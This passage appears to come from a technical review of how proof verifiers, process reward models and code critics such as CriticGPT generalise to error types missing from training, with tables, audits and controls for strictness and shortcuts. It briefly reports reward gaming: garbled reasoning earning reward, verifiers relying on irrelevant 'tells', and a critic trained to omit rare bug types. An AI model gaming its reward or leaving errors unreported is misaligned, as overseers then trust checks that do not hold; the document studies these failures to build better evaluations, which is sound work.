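where π₀(a) is its probability under the starting model, V(a) is its expected reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. No output that was possible at the start ever reaches probability zero. But τ was 0.01 in training, so an output with an expected reward only 0.1 lower than another's becomes less likely by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A separate bonus for variety reduces this factor to about 150 for outputs that were equally likely at first. A family can therefore stay possible in theory and almost never appear.

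Counting the generator's errors by family would show whether this happened, but the paper gives no such counts. It does report that a larger generator helped more than a larger PRM, which fits the idea that the range of errors limited the PRM's performance. Confirming this would require replacing some of the generated errors with hand-written misuses of theorems, retraining the PRM, and checking whether it then caught the two examples above and others like them.

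### Less variety or just less data

*ProofVerifier* describes a broader training set of 20,904 proofs from several competitions, written by people and by four language models using different methods. These methods include prompting a model to prove the statement from scratch, rephrase a reference proof, or fill in key steps hidden from a reference proof. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter verifier's results on the three error types among the test set's 97 flawed proofs.

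| Error type | Proofs | Caught by baseline | Caught after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumptions | 15 | 53.3% | 61.7% | 8.4 |
| Incomplete logic | 55 | 42.7% | 56.8% | 14.1 |
| Invented results | 27 | 41.3% | 55.6% | 14.3 |

Greater strictness is unlikely to explain these gains, because the verifier accepted about 90.6% of correct proofs before training and 90.3% after, as calculated by subtracting the flawed proofs from the overall results. Accuracy on the full test set of 238 proofs rose from 71.6% to 76.8%, and the verifier's d′ rose from about 1.2 to 1.5.

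The smaller gain on unjustified assumptions means little by itself, because with 15 proofs, a single proof changes the score by 6.7 points. The developers counted their training proofs by source, model and method, but not by type of error, so the counts don't show whether any of the three types was rare in training or whether a shortage of unjustified assumptions explains the smaller gain.

They also retrained the verifier after removing each kind of variety in turn.

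| Training data | Accuracy | Data kept | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 76.8% | 100% | |
| Without varied proof-writing methods | 69.9% | 32.2% | 6.9 |
| Without varied problem sources | 72.9% | 44.0% | 3.9 |
| Without varied models | 74.1% | 38.7% | 2.7 |

Removing variety also removed more than half of the data each time, so these runs cannot distinguish the effect of less variety from the effect of less data. Giving every run the same number of training updates did not fix this, because the smaller sets repeated their examples more often. A size-matched control, made by randomly cutting the full set to 32%, 44% or 39%, would separate the two effects. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) took a similar precaution with a PRM. After removing every step beyond the first error, it added new solutions until the total amount of step-level training matched the original.

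Some results suggest that variety mattered. The run without varied models kept less data than the run without varied sources but lost less accuracy, so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the losses. The run without varied methods scored 1.7 points below the untrained baseline, which suggests that narrow training can be worse than none. However, the standard error of an accuracy near 75% would be about 2.8 points if the 238 proofs were unrelated, and it is probably larger because they come from only 51 problems. Removing a method is also not the same as removing an error family, although the methods did tend to produce different errors; for example, filled-in proofs often overlooked a condition.

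### Bugs that a code critic learned to leave out

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier case, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that writes comments on errors in code. For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and were asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A reward model was trained to predict these rankings, and CriticGPT was trained by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

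CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally and a human rater had already caught. Its advantage over ChatGPT was smaller on these mistakes than on the inserted bugs. They report that the version trained with reinforcement learning alone had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs.

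They give no detection rates by type, so the size of this effect is unknown. But a critic can omit an error that it has learned to detect. This critic started from a model that could already comment on all kinds of bugs. If a comment on a rare type seldom matched the bug that the contractor had inserted, it would seldom have improved the critique's ranking, and it might have counted as a nitpick. Reinforcement learning could then suppress the model's existing ability to comment on that type. In a held-out test, this would appear as a negative carry-over ratio.

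The inserted bugs still helped, since critics trained without them did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, perhaps because contractors disagreed more about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to. On natural bugs, the version of CriticGPT trained with reinforcement learning alone could be less thorough than ChatGPT, but ChatGPT had also received more training. CriticGPT found more natural bugs and made fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar scale. The evidence therefore indicates that CriticGPT's training narrowed what it reported, but doesn't show that the inserted bugs made it a worse critic overall.

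Later research supports the concern about inserted bugs more than the specific finding about rare types. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, asked coding agents to add features to programs and collected the cases where the agents accidentally broke something. Training on 1,200 of these bugs gave results about 2% better than training on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. *RXSynth* (2026) cites an experiment in which artificial bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones were better training data than a larger, unfiltered set.

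Injected bugs can also make a reviewer look better than it is. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 general language models the same 42 hardware designs with either a real or an injected bug. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 injected ones, while rejecting correct designs at almost the same rate in both conditions. They had no special training as reviewers, so the gap comes from the bugs themselves. For CriticGPT, by contrast, contractors had to insert bugs that got past a critic, and people found these harder to spot than natural bugs.

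In contrast, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports no evidence that experts could reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones. This is reassuring about individual bugs, but some kinds of natural bug could still be missing from the injected set.

OpenAI has since built a code reviewer for everyday use, which can search a whole codebase and run the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms. It found a smaller share of the known problems in code written by OpenAI's own coding model than in code written by people. The paper does not break the results down by type of bug. The known problems were also ones that an earlier reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so the test would not include any type of bug that the earlier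 reviewer always missed. It is therefore still unclear whether newer critics miss rare types of bug.

### Auditing a training set for thin families

A thin family has too few varied examples in training for the verifier to learn it reliably. Finding one requires a count by error type, which few published datasets provide. Chi and Wang report counts for the 11 error types in their 20,000 flawed chains of logic. Even after they rebalanced the set to reduce the most common errors, it contains 946 circular references (4.7%) and 869 missing prerequisites (4.3%), while three confusions between logical connectives, such as treating "either but not both" as "or", make up 54%. In their broader grouping, 78.5% of the errors break a local rule of logic and 21.5% concern the structure of the argument.

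The count should cover the data that the verifier trains on after every filter. *ProofVerifier*, for example, kept a proof only if five model judgments agreed, which probably removed many subtle flaws. Its developers also checked samples from each combination of source, model and method by hand, and discarded combinations with unreliable labels. This was sensible, but it eliminated 7 of the 11 combinations that used filled-in proofs, the method that tends to produce overlooked conditions, compared with 5 of the other 19. Of the 7,003 flawed proofs in the final set, 1,489 are deliberately easy cases, such as refusals and empty answers, which teach a verifier almost nothing about errors in reasoning.

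For a set of 7,000 flawed proofs, an auditor can draw 500 at random and have two people label every flaw in them, with "other" as an option. If 4 of the 500 are circular, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.3% to 2.0%, or roughly 22 to 143 proofs in the whole set, which is precise enough to call circular proofs rare. Counting each family separately by source is also useful, because 100 circular arguments from one model about one kind of problem vary much less than 100 from many models and kinds of problem.

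Copying the rare examples is a weak remedy, since the copies contain no new errors. *Athena* (2025) reports that annotators marked only 12% of the steps in PRM800K as bad, so all the error families in that dataset share a small part of the labels. The paper also tested repeating the solutions that contained errors in a smaller dataset. Accuracy at picking answers rose from 74.8% to 75.2% when each of these solutions was used twice, stayed at 75.2% with five uses, and fell to 74.9% with ten.

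If a program or model supplies the labels, the auditor should test it too. For a system like the adversarial game, the auditor should give the oracle 50 hand-written misuses of theorems, including some that reach true statements, and count how many it labels as incorrect. If the oracle accepts most of them, generating more examples will make the problem worse, because the verifier will learn that these steps are sound. The generator's output also changes during training, so one count at the beginning isn't enough.

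Finally, the auditor compares the trained verifier with its untrained baseline on natural errors from each family that was missing or rare in training, at the same false-rejection rate. Having few training examples of a family doesn't prove that detection is poor, since training on other families may have been enough. If the trained verifier detects fewer of a family's errors than the baseline, as CriticGPT's omissions suggest can happen, training has made it worse at detecting that family.

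### After the gap is filled

When a kind of error is rare in the training data, the obvious fix is to add more examples of it. If the verifier then catches misapplied lemmas, for instance, the fix has worked for that kind of error. But the developer knew to add those examples only because someone had noticed the failures, and the verifier may have other gaps that nobody has noticed yet.

*VeriPhy* (2026) describes a critic of AI-generated video that improves without retraining. Whenever the critic misses a flaw that a person had marked, a model writes a short lesson about what to check, and the researchers merge lessons that give the same advice. The first 25 clips produced 8 distinct lessons, 50 clips produced 13, 75 produced 19 and 117 produced 33. The last 42 clips added 14 lessons, which suggests that the critic was still failing in new ways and would need more such repairs.

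The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, gives the chance that the next error belongs to a family not yet seen. It is roughly the number of families seen exactly once, divided by the number of errors examined. If an auditor sorts 200 natural errors into families and 6 families appear only once, about 3% of further errors from the same source should belong to families missing from the list. The estimate doesn't apply to a different prover, or when the verifier supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, which can make a rare flaw common.

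A developer can use a repair as a small held-out test by adding examples of one missing family and leaving another out. Suppose a verifier trained on neither family catches 40% of misapplied lemmas and 45% of circular arguments. The developer replaces some of the slips in its training data with an equal number of misapplied lemmas but adds no circular arguments. The developer then retrains the verifier and tests both families again at the same false-rejection rate. If it now catches 80% of misapplied lemmas and 46% of circular arguments, it has learned to check the conditions of lemmas, but circular arguments will need examples of their own.

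## Why detection carries over, and how to rule out shortcuts

Suppose a verifier that never trained on circular arguments catches 60% of them, while the untrained baseline catches 40%. The verifier may have learned to check whether each step of a proof follows, but four less favorable explanations also fit these results, and several could be true at once. Each leads to a further prediction that an evaluator can test.

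| Explanation of the gain | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Training taught the verifier to check whether each step follows | It points to the right step, and it also catches flaws unlike any in its training |
| Training made the verifier stricter | It also rejects more correct proofs |
| The starting model already recognised circularity, and training taught it to report what it noticed | The baseline does about as well when its prompt describes the flaw |
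| The flawed examples share a mark left by the process that produced them | The verifier also rejects correct proofs with that mark |
| The held-out family is a near copy of a family in training | The gain disappears when training includes neither family |

### A general check on each step

A verifier that checks whether each line follows should catch slips, unjustified steps and misapplied lemmas, regardless of which of these errors it was trained on. Circular arguments are harder to catch. If Lemmas A and B are each proved by citing the other, every line follows from something the proof has stated, and the only fault is the loop. Even a verifier that checked single steps perfectly could therefore miss this whole family of errors.

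Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, suggest why varied errors might teach a general skill. They fine-tuned five language models on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Models trained only on solutions with wrong answers scored about 12 points higher on general reasoning benchmarks than models trained only on solutions with right answers. The researchers explain this by treating each type of error as a separate environment, an idea from a method called invariant risk minimisation. The method looks for features Φ and a rule w for using them that

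minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), with w also minimising Rₑ(w′ ∘ Φ) over all rules w′ in every environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The same rule has to be the best one everywhere, which discourages features that work in only some environments. In a verifier, Φ would be what it notices about a proof and w would turn that into a verdict. A number that changes on recalculation is a good reason to reject a proof with a slip, but it doesn't help with unjustified steps. A line that doesn't follow from earlier lines is a good reason in both cases, so training on both families should favour that feature.

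Tian and colleagues did not test this interpretation of the result. They trained models to solve problems by imitating flawed solutions, not to reject them, and used an ordinary training loss that doesn't enforce the condition on w. The errors were also less varied than the argument needs, with 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions sharing the label "Evaluation System". A direct test would be to train verifiers on equal numbers of flawed proofs from one, two or three families and see whether detection of a fourth improves with the number of families. Even then, the feature common to all the families might be the style of the model that wrote the flaws.

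Some evidence points to a shared signal inside language models. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes a detector that reads the residual stream, the running internal state to which each layer of a model adds its output. The detector tracks how this state changes from layer to layer, which of 128 learned regions it ends in, and which way it points across six middle layers. It scores every option in a multiple-choice question and picks the highest-scoring one.

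The detector, trained only on one set of school science questions, picked the right answer 75.2% of the time on average across seven other reasoning benchmarks. A linear probe scored 64.1%, and choosing the option to which the language model assigned the highest probability scored 56.4%. Detectors trained on reasoning questions also worked on factual errors, scoring 67.1% on a benchmark that checks claims against evidence, compared with 65.1% for the model's own probabilities.

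The paper concludes that the signal is about correctness in general. The factual results support this less than they appear to, because the model's own probabilities beat the detector on the other three factual benchmarks, in one case by 72.3% to 58.2%. The detector also only chooses among supplied answers rather than judging a single answer in isolation, and the experiments include no multi-step proofs.

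Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found much less transfer. They trained linear probes to predict whether a model had answered questions correctly, using seven sets of questions. When they trained a probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh, performance dropped substantially in every case. Probes for different tasks mostly relied on different directions in the model's internal state, and transfer was better where the directions were more alike (correlation 0.59). Probes for three sets of factual questions worked on one another's questions, while those for biology and mathematics did not transfer well.

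The type of detector may explain some of the disagreement. The residual-stream paper found that a raw internal state reveals more of an answer's wording than the changes between layers do, so a linear probe on the raw state can more easily learn wording specific to one dataset. Both studies held out tasks, though, and a new task can contain familiar kinds of error.

### A stricter verifier

Training on any family of flaws can make a verifier more likely to reject proofs in general, so it will catch more flaws from every family. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs tend to give high scores to plausible wrong steps, partly because most of the steps in their training data have positive labels. Adding flawed proofs of any kind could correct that imbalance without teaching the verifier anything about circularity.

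Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, showed that a verifier's strictness can be changed without training. They had a general language model check each flawed solution 16 times and kept the solutions on which it sometimes found the error and sometimes accepted everything. They then recorded the model's internal state at the paragraph break just before it discussed the faulty step, and subtracted the average state before a false acceptance from the average state before a correct rejection. Adding the resulting direction to the model's state at each paragraph break made the model stricter, and a similar direction built from correct solutions made it more lenient.

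On MATH problems, steering Qwen3-8B toward strictness cut its false acceptances by a third at the best setting, and steering it toward leniency cut its false rejections by 56.5% at the best setting. When applied to every solution, steering in either direction reduced one kind of error but increased the other. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the model's written checks often seemed to justify a verdict it had already reached. In one case, the model accepted a step that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. After steering, it redid the calculation and got x + 59.

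That example suggests that strictness may be more than a readiness to reject. The steered model found a real error, so leaning towards rejection may have prompted it to do a calculation it had skipped. The direction came from comparing missed errors with found ones, so it may capture some ability to detect errors as well as strictness. Zhou and colleagues did not hold out any error type, so their results show that strictness could produce a held-out gain, but not how often it does.

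Strictness can also shift by accident. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, placed a finished exchange, in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution, before the solution it had to judge. This lowered false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 points, compared with unrelated text of the same length, in all 15 combinations of three models and five prompt wordings. The criterion shifted in all 15 combinations, and the shift remained significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. No change in d′ remained significant after correction, although the test for d′ was only half as sensitive. Every verifier in a held-out test should therefore judge each proof in a fresh conversation, with the same prompt.

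Comparing verifiers at the same false-rejection rate removes the effect of strictness, as the earlier example with 60% detection and 30% false rejection showed. For a generative verifier that gives only a yes or no, the evaluator can match the rates by steering the untrained baseline until it rejects as many correct proofs as the trained verifier, then compare their detection rates. If the steered baseline also catches 60% of circular arguments, training provided no benefit beyond what steering could. The examples used to find the steering direction must not include the held-out family.

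### Knowledge the starting model already had

The starting model may already recognise circular arguments from its pretraining, and training on other flaws may only prompt it to report the circular arguments too. The arithmetic probes described earlier suggest this is possible, since they detected errors that the models' output barely reflected. Zhou and colleagues provide further evidence with a more selective version of their method. Before the verifier starts writing, a small network reads its internal state and estimates whether the solution is correct. The method uses that estimate to steer the verifier towards strictness or leniency.

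With this method, a fine-tuned verifier called FARE-20B found the exact error in 37.3% of flawed competition solutions, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of correct ones, up from 76.2%. Greater strictness alone would not make it accept more correct solutions. The verifier's internal state evidently contained information that its verdicts did not use. Qwen3-8B, which had no special training as a verifier, also improved on both counts on MATH problems, but only by about two points each. The small network was trained on labelled solutions, so it may have learned to use clues such as the difficulty of the problem along with signs of error.

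To test whether the starting model could already recognise the held-out flaw, the evaluator can describe that flaw in the baseline's prompt and use the same prompt for flawed and correct proofs. Suppose the baseline then catches 58% of circular arguments at the original false-rejection rate, close to the trained verifier's 60%. In that case, the starting model could already recognise most of the circular arguments that the trained verifier caught, and training mainly changed what it reported. If the description raises the baseline's detection rate only from 40% to 42%, this explanation becomes less likely, though a different description might have helped more.

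Another test uses a rule that the starting model can't have seen in training. For example, a problem defines a ◇ b as a + b + ab and states that a ◇ b is greater than a whenever a and b are both positive. A flawed proof cites this rule to show that (−3) ◇ (−1) is greater than −3. The conclusion is true, since the left-hand side is −1, but the rule doesn't cover negative numbers. To reject the proof for the right reason, the verifier has to check whether −3 and −1 meet the rule's stated condition. If it gets better at detecting such errors after training on slips and unjustified steps, it has become better at checking conditions, and memorised facts about particular theorems can't explain the gain.

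Training may teach a verifier a new skill or bring out one the starting model already had. The difference matters for flaws that nobody has listed, because bringing out existing knowledge helps only with flaws the starting model can already recognise. For everyday checking, it may not matter.

### A mark left by the production process

Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the label in training but has little to do with the task. For reward models, *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, stock phrases and confident wording among the usual shortcuts. With injected flaws, patterns in the editing model's writing can also be shortcuts, as the phrase "Observe carefully that" was in the earlier example.

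Even a crude shortcut can produce high scores. The residual-stream paper left out two popular question sets, TriviaQA and HaluEval, because always choosing the shortest answer scored 88.8% on one and 95.9% on the other. A detector trained on either set could have scored well on the other just by measuring length.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a game in which a prover always argues for "yes" and a verifier tries to give the right answer. They warn that the verifier can reach high accuracy without checking the argument, by spotting a "tell", an irrelevant feature of the prover's messages that happens to go with the right answer.

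One way to rule out shortcuts is to freeze the verifier and keep training the prover to fool it. The prover can then drop any habit the verifier relied on to detect false claims, and the verifier can't adapt in response. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign, but it could see only part of the image and relied on the prover to suggest where to look. In this test, a verifier trained against an adversarial prover still rejected almost every false claim, while one trained with a prover that always helped it accepted every false claim.

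These tasks are far simpler than checking proofs, and Anil and colleagues note that a verifier could pass the test and still accept false arguments that are hard to find. The method also needs a reliable way to tell when the prover's claim is false. The answer is known in the image task, but for proofs, the evaluator would train a writer to produce circular arguments that the frozen verifier accepts, and mathematicians would have to confirm that the accepted ones were still circular. The writer might learn to write correct proofs instead.

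### A near copy in training

The held-out error family may be nearly the same as a training family with a different name. Off-by-one errors and wrong operators in arithmetic are an obvious example. Azizian and colleagues found low transfer between unlike tasks, which suggests that similarity can matter a great deal.

Holding out a second family shows where the gain came from. Suppose the four training families have 1,000 flawed proofs each. The evaluator removes circular arguments together with each of the other families in turn, which gives three runs with 2,000 flawed proofs each. These are invented results at 10% false rejection, with a baseline of 40%:

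| Families removed from training | Circular arguments caught |
|---|---|
| Circular arguments only | 60% |
| Circular arguments and slips | 57% |
| Circular arguments and misapplied lemmas | 56% |
| Circular arguments and unjustified steps | 43% |

Most of the gain depended on unjustified steps. Many of the circular proofs may also contain an unjustified step, or the two families may require a similar skill, since a reader has to ask what supports a line in both cases. Annotators can test this by sorting the circular proofs again without seeing the labels or the verdicts. If the verifier mainly caught proofs that the annotators also call unjustified, the families overlap too much for the result to count as generalisation. If it caught clear circular arguments just as often, the shared skill is the better explanation.

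Testing every pair among four families takes six extra training runs, or 18 with three seeds. An evaluator who can't do that many runs should start with the pair that annotators confuse most often.

### Diagnosing a bad score

A verifier can also fail on a held-out family for reasons that have little to do with generalisation. The simplest is that it lacks the necessary mathematical knowledge.

Proofs that misapply a lemma are especially likely to reach a true conclusion anyway. The alternating series test says that an infinite sum converges if its terms alternate in sign and their sizes shrink steadily to zero. Suppose a proof contains the sentence, "The signs alternate and the terms tend to zero, so the series converges." If the terms have size 1/n, the proof only needs to add that the sizes shrink steadily. But if the size is 1/n³ when n is odd and 1/n² when n is even, the test does not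 apply, because the sizes don't shrink steadily. For example, the third term has size 1/27 and the fourth has size 1/16. The series still converges for a different reason, so checking the conclusion would not reveal the error.

The sentence in the proof is the same in both cases, so the verifier can tell them apart only if it has learned that the sizes must shrink steadily, or can work this out by trying to prove the test. Training on slips teaches it to recalculate, and training on circular arguments may teach it to trace where a claim came from, but neither supplies the missing condition. Training on other families can at most teach it to look for conditions, and each new lemma has its own. Misuses of theorems were also the errors that the adversarially trained PRM kept accepting.

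The evaluator can test for missing knowledge by adding the lemma's full statement to the prompt for both flawed and correct proofs. If detection rises sharply at the same false-rejection rate, the verifier could compare the lemma's condition with the case but had not learned the condition or failed to retrieve it. If detection barely changes, the verifier probably isn't making that comparison.

A verifier can also miss circular arguments because the flaw is visible only across distant steps. A PRM typically scores a step from the problem and the steps up to that point. The line that supposes the conclusion is harmless on its own, and the fault may appear only 15 steps later, when the proof treats the supposition as established. To test whether distance is the problem, the evaluator can write versions of the same circular argument with 2, 8 and 15 valid steps between the supposition and its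 use, and lengthen the correct proofs in the same way. If detection falls as the gap grows, the verifier can recognise circularity but fails to connect distant steps.

Finally, the labels may be wrong or disputable, as with a circular proof whose steps are all reversible. Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked 50 of their models' false rejections by hand and judged 82% of them to be simply wrong. An evaluator should do the same with accepted proofs from the held-out family. Two mathematicians can mark 50 of them, mixed with correct proofs and with the original labels hidden. If they accept 20 of the 50, the true rate of false acceptance is much lower than the measured rate.

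### Controls before crediting the verifier

Matched correct proofs, rewritten by the same model that injected the flaws, are the most direct check for traces left by the injection process. Paraphrasing is an alternative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paraphrased the good and bad responses in its benchmark and found that reward models still scored the good ones higher. With proofs, someone has to confirm that the paraphrase did not repair the flaw or add a new one.

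Edits meant to leave a solution's correctness unchanged can test whether the verifier depends on layout. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) applied three kinds of edit to 4,687 solutions, half of which already contained an injected error: adding steps that restated earlier ones, reordering steps without breaking their dependencies, and inserting words such as "clearly". The table shows how strongly each model's scores correlated with correctness before the edits, and how far that correlation fell.

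| Model | Before edits | Fall with restatements | Fall with reordering | Fall with confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

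Confident wording had little effect, but restatements and reordering had a larger one. RLHFlow-PRM looks robust only because its scores had little to do with correctness even before these changes. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were sensitive to reordering, which suggests they may struggle to detect circular arguments, because a verifier has to track which steps depend on which, regardless of their order.

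Some of the effect of restatements is simple arithmetic. If a PRM's score for a solution is the average over its k steps, adding m steps changes the score by

m/(k + m) × (average of the new steps − average of the old steps).

If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding two restatements that score 0.90 to eight steps that average 0.60 raises it from 0.60 to 0.66, although the reasoning is no better. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, adding restatements raised the scores of 47.6% of solutions by more than a tenth. Using the lowest step score instead of the average avoids this particular problem, as long as the restatements don't change the scores of the original steps.

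The edits need checking too. Three annotators examined 500 edited solutions and found that reordering had damaged the reasoning in 11.3% of the reordered ones, so Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases they identified. They also reviewed 200 of the solutions with injected errors, and 98% kept the original style. A verifier may still detect traces that people miss. The instructions placed every error exactly in the middle of a solution, so a verifier trained on this data could learn to flag steps because they are in the middle.

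A verifier can pass this control and still check solutions poorly. One PRM in *Reward Under Attack* (2026) ignored changes of style but also failed to penalise solutions that did not match the question.

Asking the verifier to name the exact fault is a stronger test. *ProofVerifier* used a second model to screen out garbled reasoning after finding that such reasoning could earn a reward if it happened to end in the right verdict. The second model did not judge the mathematics, so a fluent but mistaken objection would pass. In the held-out test, graders should compare the fault each verifier names with the known one, without knowing which verifier named it.

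The reasons a verifier gives for rejecting correct work can also reveal problems with the test materials. In the restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, when reviews had no restaurant names attached, the stated reason for about 60% of false rejections was that the model could not tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this reason, although some models still rejected good recommendations. If a verifier's false rejections share a cause like this, fixing the test materials may help more than changing the threshold.

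Testing on natural errors shows whether the gain holds outside the injected examples. Wu and colleagues found that a model can catch injected errors and still miss very similar natural ones.

Apart from the second held-out family, none of these controls requires training another verifier.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Result that casts doubt on a good score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text rewritten by the same process | Has the model that injected the flaws rewrite correct proofs | The verifier rejects the rewritten proofs much more often than the originals, which suggests a production mark |
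| Harmless edits | Restates steps, reorders independent ones and varies the wording in flawed and correct proofs | Verdicts change although the reasoning is equally sound, which suggests reliance on layout |
| Naming the exact fault | Counts a detection only if the step and the reason are right | Rejections rise above the baseline but correctly explained rejections do not, which suggests strictness or a production mark |
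| Natural errors | Tests natural errors from the held-out family and from the training families | The gain on the held-out family disappears while the gain on the training families remains, which suggests that it depended on how the held-out flaws were injected |
| A second held-out family | Retrains without the held-out family and its closest relative | The gain falls much further than when an unrelated family is the second one removed, which suggests a near copy or a skill specific to that pair |
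| Baseline at matched strictness | Adjusts the threshold or steers the baseline to the same false-rejection rate | The baseline catches as many flaws as the trained verifier, which suggests strictness |
| Baseline with the flaw described | Adds a description of the held-out flaw to the baseline's prompt | The baseline nearly matches the trained verifier, which suggests existing knowledge |
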